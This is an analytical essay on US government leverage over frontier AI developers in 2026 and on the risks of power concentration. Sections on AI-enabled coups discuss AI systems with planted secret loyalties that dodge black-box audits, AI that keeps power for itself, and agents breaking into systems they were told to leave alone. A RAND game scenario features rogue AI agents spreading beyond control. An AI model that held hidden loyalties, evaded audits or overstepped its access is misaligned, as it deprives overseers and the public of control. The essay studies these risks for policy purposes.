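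Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for the mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that today's models are too unreliable to choose targets alone. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon uses any frontier model in autonomous weapons, so the dispute was mainly about who decides on future uses.

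On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. The next day the United States attacked Iran using a targeting system that included Claude.

Hegseth relied on two laws. One of them lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier without notice or a chance to respond, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* explains, and the Pentagon had never publicly used it against any company. Anthropic challenged both designations in court, with opposite results:

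- On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

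The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own systems, but its contractors may use Claude for other work. This is sensible, because an army has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object to its orders during a war, and it can buy elsewhere. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Google did so even though 600 employees had signed a letter against giving in, according to *The Once And Future Fable #5* by Mowshowitz (thezvi). The order to contractors went much further than was necessary to give the Pentagon a reliable supplier.

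The contract itself gave the government little leverage. Its $200 million ceiling was about 0.4% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic announced in May. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. But Anthropic claims that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

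### Export controls

Governments use export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and can impose them within hours. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a US government order to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

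The government's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that the export controls on Anthropic's models were based on national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing all frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

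On 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day. Defenders had gone two weeks without Mythos 5, and some foreign governments had renewed their efforts to rely less on American technology. The order also affected Anthropic's internal work more than a delayed release would have, because it cut off the company's foreign researchers from its best models.

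Export controls are much less useful against open-weight models. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The American government can therefore restrain Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, far more easily than it can restrain the Chinese developers that publish theirs.

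### Licensing

A licensing system requires developers to get permission before they release, or perhaps train, a powerful model. The June order explicitly says it does not create one. But on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

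Adam Conner, a technology policy expert at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the national security website Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) points out that the administration has not released the framework that the June order called for, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

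Conner is a political opponent of the administration, but Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, also described the events of June as improvised pre-approval. That description fits what happened to GPT-5.6, but whether it still fits depends on a framework that the public can't read. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

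A normal licence comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. In June developers faced the delays of a licensing system without those protections. Neither they nor investors could know what would satisfy the government. Informal requests create the same problem, such as the one the NSA reportedly made later in the year to pause cryptography research.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Mowshowitz accepts that the United States now restricts its best models more than China does, but replies that the American models are more capable, and that China is stricter than the United States was when American models were as capable as China's are now.

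Licensing may also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force could coordinate the use of existing powers, including export controls and procurement, but a president can't give it powers that Congress hasn't granted. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that much of its work will be secret.

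### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which the publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much else they would require:

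| Proposal | Backing | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

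The FRONTIER Act had support from both parties when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The revised bill addresses that objection.

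The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address a system that a company doesn't release, because evaluators inside the company could see it. The act is also close to what Amodei proposed in November. Its weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the main events of *AI 2027*. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would give the government a clear veto over releases, but a developer could still use an unapproved model for its own research.

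None of the bills would end the president's control over decisions. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can fire the heads of almost all regulators at will, except the central bank, so even a separate AI commission would probably have to answer to the White House. Conner therefore wants mandatory disclosure, court review, and a right for Congress to overturn a decision to restrict a model. These protections seem worth having under any president, because a secret veto over models would let the president grant or withhold valuable favours.

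### Compelled priority access

On 24 February, before settling on the supply-chain designation, Hegseth told Amodei that he might take the stronger step of using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Officials regularly use it to make suppliers fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, regards this power as well established.

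Priority access to a developer's chips would matter more if models improved while chips stayed scarce. If the armed forces claimed 60% of those chips in a crisis, hospitals, businesses and the developer's own safety researchers would have to share the rest.

The Act also lets the president make companies accept contracts and decide how they allocate goods and services. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits. Rozenshtein considers two demands that Hegseth might have made under it:

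- **Claude without its contractual limits.** The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favours the government.
- **A retrained Claude without its built-in restrictions.** This looks like an order to make a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. It might also force the company to express values it rejects, which raises free-speech questions.

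Hegseth could put pressure on a company without being sure of winning in court. The Act makes refusal a crime, so a company would probably obey under protest and sue at once, and the threat alone might change its mind. The threat was also hard to reconcile with the designation that followed, because officials were treating the same product as both essential and too risky to buy.

Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February. The extension then in force ran only through September 2026, so any use of the Act after that depends on Congress having renewed it.

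### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has used role-playing games to explore what officials might do in an AI crisis. Each two-hour game has 10 to 16 players, who are chosen for their careers, experience and knowledge and need no preparation. They play the president's senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. The crisis unfolds over two turns, and the players recommend to the president how to respond.

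Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

Players often recommended investing public money in AI and relaxing energy rules. They also saw an opportunity to give developers access to sensitive or classified data. They disagreed about how far to go, largely because of differing views on the value of being first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required skipping the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an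 understanding with China.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a game scenario in which a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, investigators trace the attack to AI agents spreading around the world outside anyone's control. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They asked for three things to be ready in advance: experts who could analyse an AI system quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. Many noted that the necessary experts work mostly for AI companies, so the government would need the developers' help.

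Games like these help identify what officials would want to know. In both scenarios, players struggled to judge technical claims they couldn't check. The government had a similar problem in June 2026, when it had to decide how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. According to Ball, its testing body, CAISI, was under a stop-work order for most of the episode.

The games are much weaker evidence about which policy would work. All the players were on the American side, so no Chinese team could retaliate against an aggressive move, and no company could sue. The designers also decided in advance that the crisis would happen. RAND plans to draw conclusions about the best policies only after many more runs, so the recommendations so far are best read as lists of things to prepare.

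### A Manhattan Project for AI

The strongest measures would put the government in charge of building AI. In a state-led joint project, companies could stay privately owned but lend staff and chips to a government-run programme. Aschenbrenner expects such a project by 2027 or 2028. Under nationalisation, the government would own the developer.

A president probably could not nationalise a developer without Congress. Harry Truman tried to seize the steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he could not do so on his own. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. Valued at 20 times its annualised revenue in May, Anthropic alone would cost $940 billion, about a year of US defence spending.

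The best argument for a single government project is that it would end the race among American companies. A company that paused for three months could lose its place to a domestic rival, but a single project that did the same would give up only part of the lead over China. It could therefore more easily take time for safety work. The project could also combine the companies' chips for larger training runs and share safety research that they now keep to themselves. Elected officials, rather than a few executives, would decide how to use the results, which many people would prefer.

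The security argument is less convincing. One site is easier to guard than several, but a spy who gets in can steal everything, as Soviet spies showed at the original Manhattan Project. Secret work also requires security clearances, which many foreign researchers would struggle to get. Segal reports that China trains nearly half the world's top AI researchers, so a project that excluded them could lose some of its best people to foreign competitors.

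AI development also differs from the atomic bomb in how it is funded. The government was the bomb's only customer and paid for all of it. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people, and those sales help pay for the next model. A secret project that stopped selling its best models would need taxpayers to replace the income. If it kept selling them, it would face the same commercial pressures that AI companies face today.

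A single project would also be more likely to miss its own mistakes. The makers of a superintelligence could not test its aims the way scientists tested the atomic bomb in the desert in 1945, so it helps to have several developers with different methods and outside reviewers who can compare them. Secrecy would keep most of those reviewers out. It would also weaken elections as a check, because voters can't judge a project they know nothing about, and officials could more easily abuse their control of it. Segal warns that even a government that merely oversteps in its dealings with the companies would slow innovation and reduce foreign trust in American technology.

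Merging the companies' teams and computers would also take time. If it delayed research by six months, the United States could lose most or all of its lead before the project properly started.

For now the case against a single project is stronger, because lighter measures could provide many of the same benefits. Congress could require tests of models that companies use only internally, and could let competitors agree on a pause without breaking antitrust law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June already directs officials to help developers secure their data centres. That would change if a company came close to superintelligence and its American rivals refused to slow down. Officials might then have only weeks to decide, and some of RAND's players were ready to skip normal procedures in such a crisis. Congress would therefore need to set the limits of an emergency project in advance.

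## Seizure of power by a person or company

A government in charge of a superintelligence could use it against its own citizens, and a developer in charge of one might become stronger than its government. Power concentration means that control over decisions that used to need many people's consent passes to one person, company or state. The cases differ in who gains the power:

- A head of government escapes constitutional limits, for example by using the army to cancel an election.
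- A company or its leaders gain control over a state, by force or by making officials dependent on them.
- One state gains control over others, up to the world domination in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

Lawful state control of a developer is different, as long as courts and voters can still reverse it.

Power is already unequal, but nobody holds close to all of it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Of the two domestic cases, a head of government starts from the easier position, already commanding an army and a civil service. This fits research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which found that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups.

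### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known case for taking this danger seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Their central argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it, needs many people to fight, administer and work for them.
2. Those people can refuse, and enough refusals will defeat the attempt.
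3. Advanced AI could do most of their work.
4. A small group could control the AI systems and make sure that they obeyed.
5. A small group could therefore seize power without needing anyone else's consent.

Large undertakings have always needed a lot of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours notes that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Any of these workers can resign, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Someone planning a coup has to persuade thousands of people to take part, and any of them could leak the plan.

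The fourth premise is the least certain, because an AI system can refuse orders too. Developers already train their models to refuse some requests. A model trained to obey the constitution might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript. Automation would then move the power to refuse from soldiers and clerks to whoever decides how the AI behaves.

### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a seizure easier. One is AI that is loyal to an individual. Soldiers and officials in most democracies owe their loyalty to the constitution or the state. A head of government could insist that military and civilian AI systems follow their personal orders instead, perhaps arguing that a crisis leaves no time for legal review. Anyone who saw the systems' instructions could tell, but secrecy rules might keep most people from seeing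 them.

Another danger is an AI system with a secret loyalty, which would do its official job well but favour someone else's interests when it mattered. People inside the developer are best placed to create one, though a foreign intelligence service might also try. The loyalty could spread to later models, because AI models help to build their successors, and to governments, because they buy models from companies. An army might then depend on a system without anyone in the army knowing whose interests it served.

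The last is exclusive access, when only a few people can use systems far better than everyone else's. This already happens briefly before each release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without oversight, they could gradually come to use it for their own ends. Exclusive access is probably the most important of the three for a company, which would need a large advantage to make up for having no army.

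### The Kapp Putsch

Germany's Kapp Putsch of 1920 is a good test of the argument, because soldiers, officials and workers all had to decide whether to obey. On 13 March, several thousand troops from a brigade the government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin. The elected government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, declared himself chancellor.

Kapp then found he could not govern, and he gave up after four days. Senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature. Millions of workers went on strike, which stopped the trains and cut off much of Berlin's power.

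If AI systems that obeyed Kapp had been paying the bills, running the railways and operating the power stations, the strike would have achieved little, and the officials' refusal would have mattered only if the systems had required their approval. The putsch therefore supports the claim that people can defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate, and that automation could remove that protection.

But refusal also helped Kapp at the start. When the government asked the army to defend it, most senior commanders would not order their men to fire on fellow soldiers. Automation would have helped whichever side the machines obeyed. If they had obeyed the elected government, the putsch might have ended on the first morning.

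When the armed forces do follow the plotters, they can overthrow even a government that is gaining votes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that Chilean President Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973. The military overthrew him six months later.

A seizure of power using AI might also be harder to undo. If machines did all the work and fighting, citizens could not pressure the government by striking or defeat it by force. When a dictator dies, the successor sometimes relaxes control, but 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could keep enforcing a dead ruler's aims permanently.

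### What could stop a seizure

Courts can declare a seizure illegal, but they need officials to enforce the ruling. Courts are also slow compared with AI. Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic came six months after the Pentagon's designation of the company, and six months is about the length of the American lead over China in AI.

Rival companies are a stronger obstacle for now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar models, so if the leaders of one company tried to overpower the government, officials could turn to the other two for help. That protection would weaken if one company went through an intelligence explosion in secret, and it would disappear if the government merged all three into one project, which is another reason to be wary of a Manhattan Project for AI.

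A coup may not need most of an army, so the slow pace of military automation may not prevent one, even though most weapons still need people. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other units not to intervene. A small automated force might be enough if the human soldiers hesitated. An army that did automate would also have to protect its machines from hackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a cyberattack on such an army could give the attacker control of its weapons, whereas most attacks can only destroy them.

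A developer needs chips, electricity and data centres, many of which belong to others, so still more people would have a chance to refuse to cooperate. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Heads of government would have a similar problem, because AI would strengthen the state but leave its leaders reliant on the companies that provide the AI. A president and a developer could therefore check each other, unless they worked together.

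The plotters would also have to trust their AI, which would be reckless after a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into systems they were supposed to leave alone. Someone who replaced all the soldiers and officials with AI would have nobody left to help them if the AI kept the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful person, but the people most willing to seize a country may not be careful.

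Together these obstacles make a sudden coup by an AI company very unlikely in the next year or two. Mature democracies almost never have coups. The obstacles do less to stop an elected leader who already commands the armed forces, and they might not stop a gradual loss of control at all.

### Losing control without a coup

80,000 Hours illustrates the gradual route with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex automates AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion. Competitors follow within months. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

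By 2032 AI companies pay most of the federal government's taxes. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its main competitor, but the council's economic models predict a collapse if the merger fails, and the president drops the idea. By 2035 the executives could take over openly, but they have no need to, because their AI systems already write most of the proposals and assess the options.

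No soldier in this scenario receives an illegal order, so nobody has an obvious moment to refuse. The scenario depends on officials relying on advice from one company with a large stake in their decisions. A government could avoid that reliance fairly easily by asking a rival company's model the same questions, but this would be harder if all the good models came from companies that shared an interest in the answers.

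A government that depends on taxing its citizens' wages has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, its self-interest would lie in pleasing those companies instead.

### Would wider access help?

The simplest answer to exclusive access is to give more people access, which could help citizens resist a dictator but might also help a terrorist make a weapon. 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrating AI in a few hands could reduce the risk of misuse and ease the competitive pressure to neglect safety, but adds that a contest for control might make everyone more reckless.

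The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the two risks depend on different numbers. Suppose that each institution with full access has a 10% chance of going along with an illegal seizure, and that any one of them could stop it. With one institution, the chance that nobody stops the seizure is 10%. With three independent institutions, it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose that one user in a million would try to use an unrestricted model for mass murder:

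| Who has unrestricted access | Chance that nobody stops a seizure | Expected number of would-be mass murderers with access |
|---|---|---|
| One institution, 1,000 users | 10% | 0.001 |
| Three institutions, 3,000 users | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| The public, 100 million users | Below 0.1% | 100 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for a wide range of numbers. Giving a few more institutions access to the model provides most of the protection against a seizure of power. Opening it to everyone adds little further protection and a great deal of danger. The public could still have a version with safeguards.

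The risk of a seizure of power is a reason to give Congress, the courts and independent auditors access to a powerful model if the president's staff has one. They could use it to examine the executive's plans and check the advice officials receive. Governments could also buy from several developers, so that no single company's model runs everything.

Checks on power are weak when the institutions that provide them aren't independent. A president's party may control Congress, and presidents appoint judges. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly argues that dividing armed forces to prevent coups, a practice called counterbalancing, helps only if no single group can block every way of restoring lawful control. A country might have an army, a national guard and a federal police force, each with its own AI supplier. If all three suppliers used one company's data centres, that company could disable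 all three forces' AI systems at once, and the division would protect the country much less than expected.

### Rules and audits

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents describing how their models should behave. A published rule that models must not help anyone seize power illegally would let outsiders test whether the models follow it, and a secret exception for the company's chief executive would become a scandal if it leaked. The rule would also need to cover the versions used inside the company and by the government, because those matter most and outsiders usually can't test them.

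Armies have reasons to resist such rules, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The Pentagon's own standard, "any lawful use", is a poor safeguard against a coup, because a coup puts in doubt who may give lawful orders. Kapp, for example, claimed to be chancellor. A military AI would need instructions for what to do when two people claimed to be in command. If it stopped taking new orders until a court or legislature decided between them, it could not take part in a coup, but an enemy might be able to paralyse the army by faking a dispute.

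A published rule also doesn't protect against a hidden loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors without inside access mostly missed loyalties that researchers had planted in AI models, while checks of the training data worked much better. Auditors therefore need to see the training data, which developers guard closely. Someone other than the developer's leaders should appoint the auditors, because those leaders would be among the people under investigation.

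If officials gain the power to inspect and control developers, a company will find it harder to seize power, but the government may find it easier. This is a good reason to divide oversight, for example by having auditors report to Congress as well as to the president's regulator.

### Who could check Anthropic's leaders?

Anthropic is a useful case because it had to tell investors who would control it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the classes of stock in the company's filing of 26 October 2026. Four of them matter here:

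| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | At most 49.9%, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

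The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they own roughly 10% of the company, and would own about 2% after giving away the 80% they have each pledged. The Class F share would give them 50.1% of the vote either way. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, that share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days.

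Public shareholders therefore can't remove the leaders as long as the founders vote together. Investors accepted this, and the shares opened 34% above the sale price on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported earlier that the extra votes were meant to protect the leaders from outside shareholders. That protection could be good for safety, since shareholders might have tried to stop a costly delay like the one in November, but it would make it just as hard for them to stop a bad decision.

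The trust is the main formal check. It can choose a majority of the directors, who could dismiss the chief executive. One of its five seats is vacant, and the others are held by the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the charity executive Neil Shah, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That is less of a weakness for preventing a seizure of power, because people with long experience of public institutions may recognise an abuse of authority sooner than a machine-learning expert would.

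The trust's independence is harder to judge. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the trustees elect their own successors and that the agreement governing the trust is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In early October, before the share sale, the trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors but had left one seat vacant. Its directors held only three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie, so they could not have outvoted a united management.

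Even a fully staffed board can't respond to misuse it doesn't know about. If a few insiders misused an unreleased model, the directors would probably learn of it from an auditor or an employee. Employees could also threaten to leave, which would hurt Anthropic while it depends on them. But that threat weakens as Claude does more of the research, so Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should have its own auditors before the company needs far fewer people.

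### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees are a useful check only if they can speak without losing their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say what the information was.

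The researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

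The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer whose research could help criminals or foreign spies has to enforce its secrecy rules, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and decided the punishment, and because it has refused to give details, outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair. Other employees may now tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the firings.

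Better rules could protect both legitimate secrets and the people who report abuses. A developer and its evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may share, and an independent body could review any dismissal over a disclosure. Legal protection would have to cover reports to outside evaluators, since a law limited to reports to government agencies might not have helped Korbak. It should also cover reports to Congress or a court, because an employee who suspected the president of planning to misuse AI could not safely report it to an agency that the president controls.

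## Races between states

Audits, court reviews and careful testing take time, and a government that fears a rival state may decide it doesn't have time for them. A race is a competition in which each side accepts risks that it would refuse if the other slowed down. Both sides may know they would be safer if both slowed down, but neither wants to do so alone.

Commercial rivalry is usually milder than a race between states. When two phone makers hurry to release a new model, customers mostly benefit, and a company whose phones catch fire has to recall them. No sensible company would sell a product with an even chance of exploding. By contrast, the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that Washington and Beijing are already in a "suicide region", where each understands that AGI is unsafe but fears the other's success more.

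*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes conflicting views on how dangerous competition between AI companies is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks that companies are already cutting corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers typically got a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Congress could stop American companies from cutting corners by imposing the same rule on all of them, but no authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China.

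### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race as a simple game. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team's payoff depends on the result:

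| Result | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and its AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster | 0 |

Enmity, written *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. The more skilful team usually wins if μ is large, but a team can easily win by neglecting safety if μ is small.

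Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1, μ is 2, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same level of safety, *s*, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.005*s*. But it also makes a disaster more likely by 0.01 in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Since *s* can't exceed 1, the gain is never larger than the loss, and both teams remain completely safe. If μ were 1, the gain would double to 0.01*s*, and both teams would cut their safety to 0.5.

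### Why more information can increase the danger

If each team learns its own capability, a weak team knows that it will probably lose if it is careful, so it has little to lose by being careless. Each team's best choice is a safety level of *c*/2. When both teams are weak, even the winner is careless, and the overall risk of disaster rises from zero to one third.

If both teams know both capabilities, how safe the leader can be depends on the size of the gap between them. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it stayed completely safe, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.7. The leader therefore cuts its safety too, and this continues until the leader's safety falls to 0.3. The follower could then win only by abandoning safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster, so it stops. The leader wins with a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps,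 the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Public information can be safer than private information when teams are less hostile and skill matters little, as the third row shows.

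The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead leaves room for caution, because a leader ahead by 1 or more in the model can be completely safe. The danger is greatest when rivals know they are almost level, and OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to that position than the United States and China are.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the RAND volume, takes the opposite view of information. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments can't see what their rivals have and so assume the worst. A faster race with visible benchmarks might then be safer. The two arguments are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with careless engineering and Kreps with war by miscalculation. But Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress, which is doubtful when developers use their best models for weeks before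 announcing them. A faster race would also leave less time for safety work. Information about rivals' precautions would be more useful than information about their capabilities, because each government would need it to trust the other's promise to be careful.

### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, starts with a game of this kind between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the contest less stable. In the last version, the shared risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation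 build up over time and could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

A separate RAND model, from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a formula for when the change happens. Each country either holds back or speeds up by neglecting safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one country races, the other has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first anyway. If either country races, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

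(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone. If *c* is larger than that gain, each country does best by holding back, as long as the other does the same.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so the gain from racing alone is 0.3 × 80 = 24. One country's payoffs are then:

| What happens | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 | *c* = 40, doubled if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
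| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 74 | 44 | 44 |
| It holds back alone | 26 | −4 | −4 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 | −20 |

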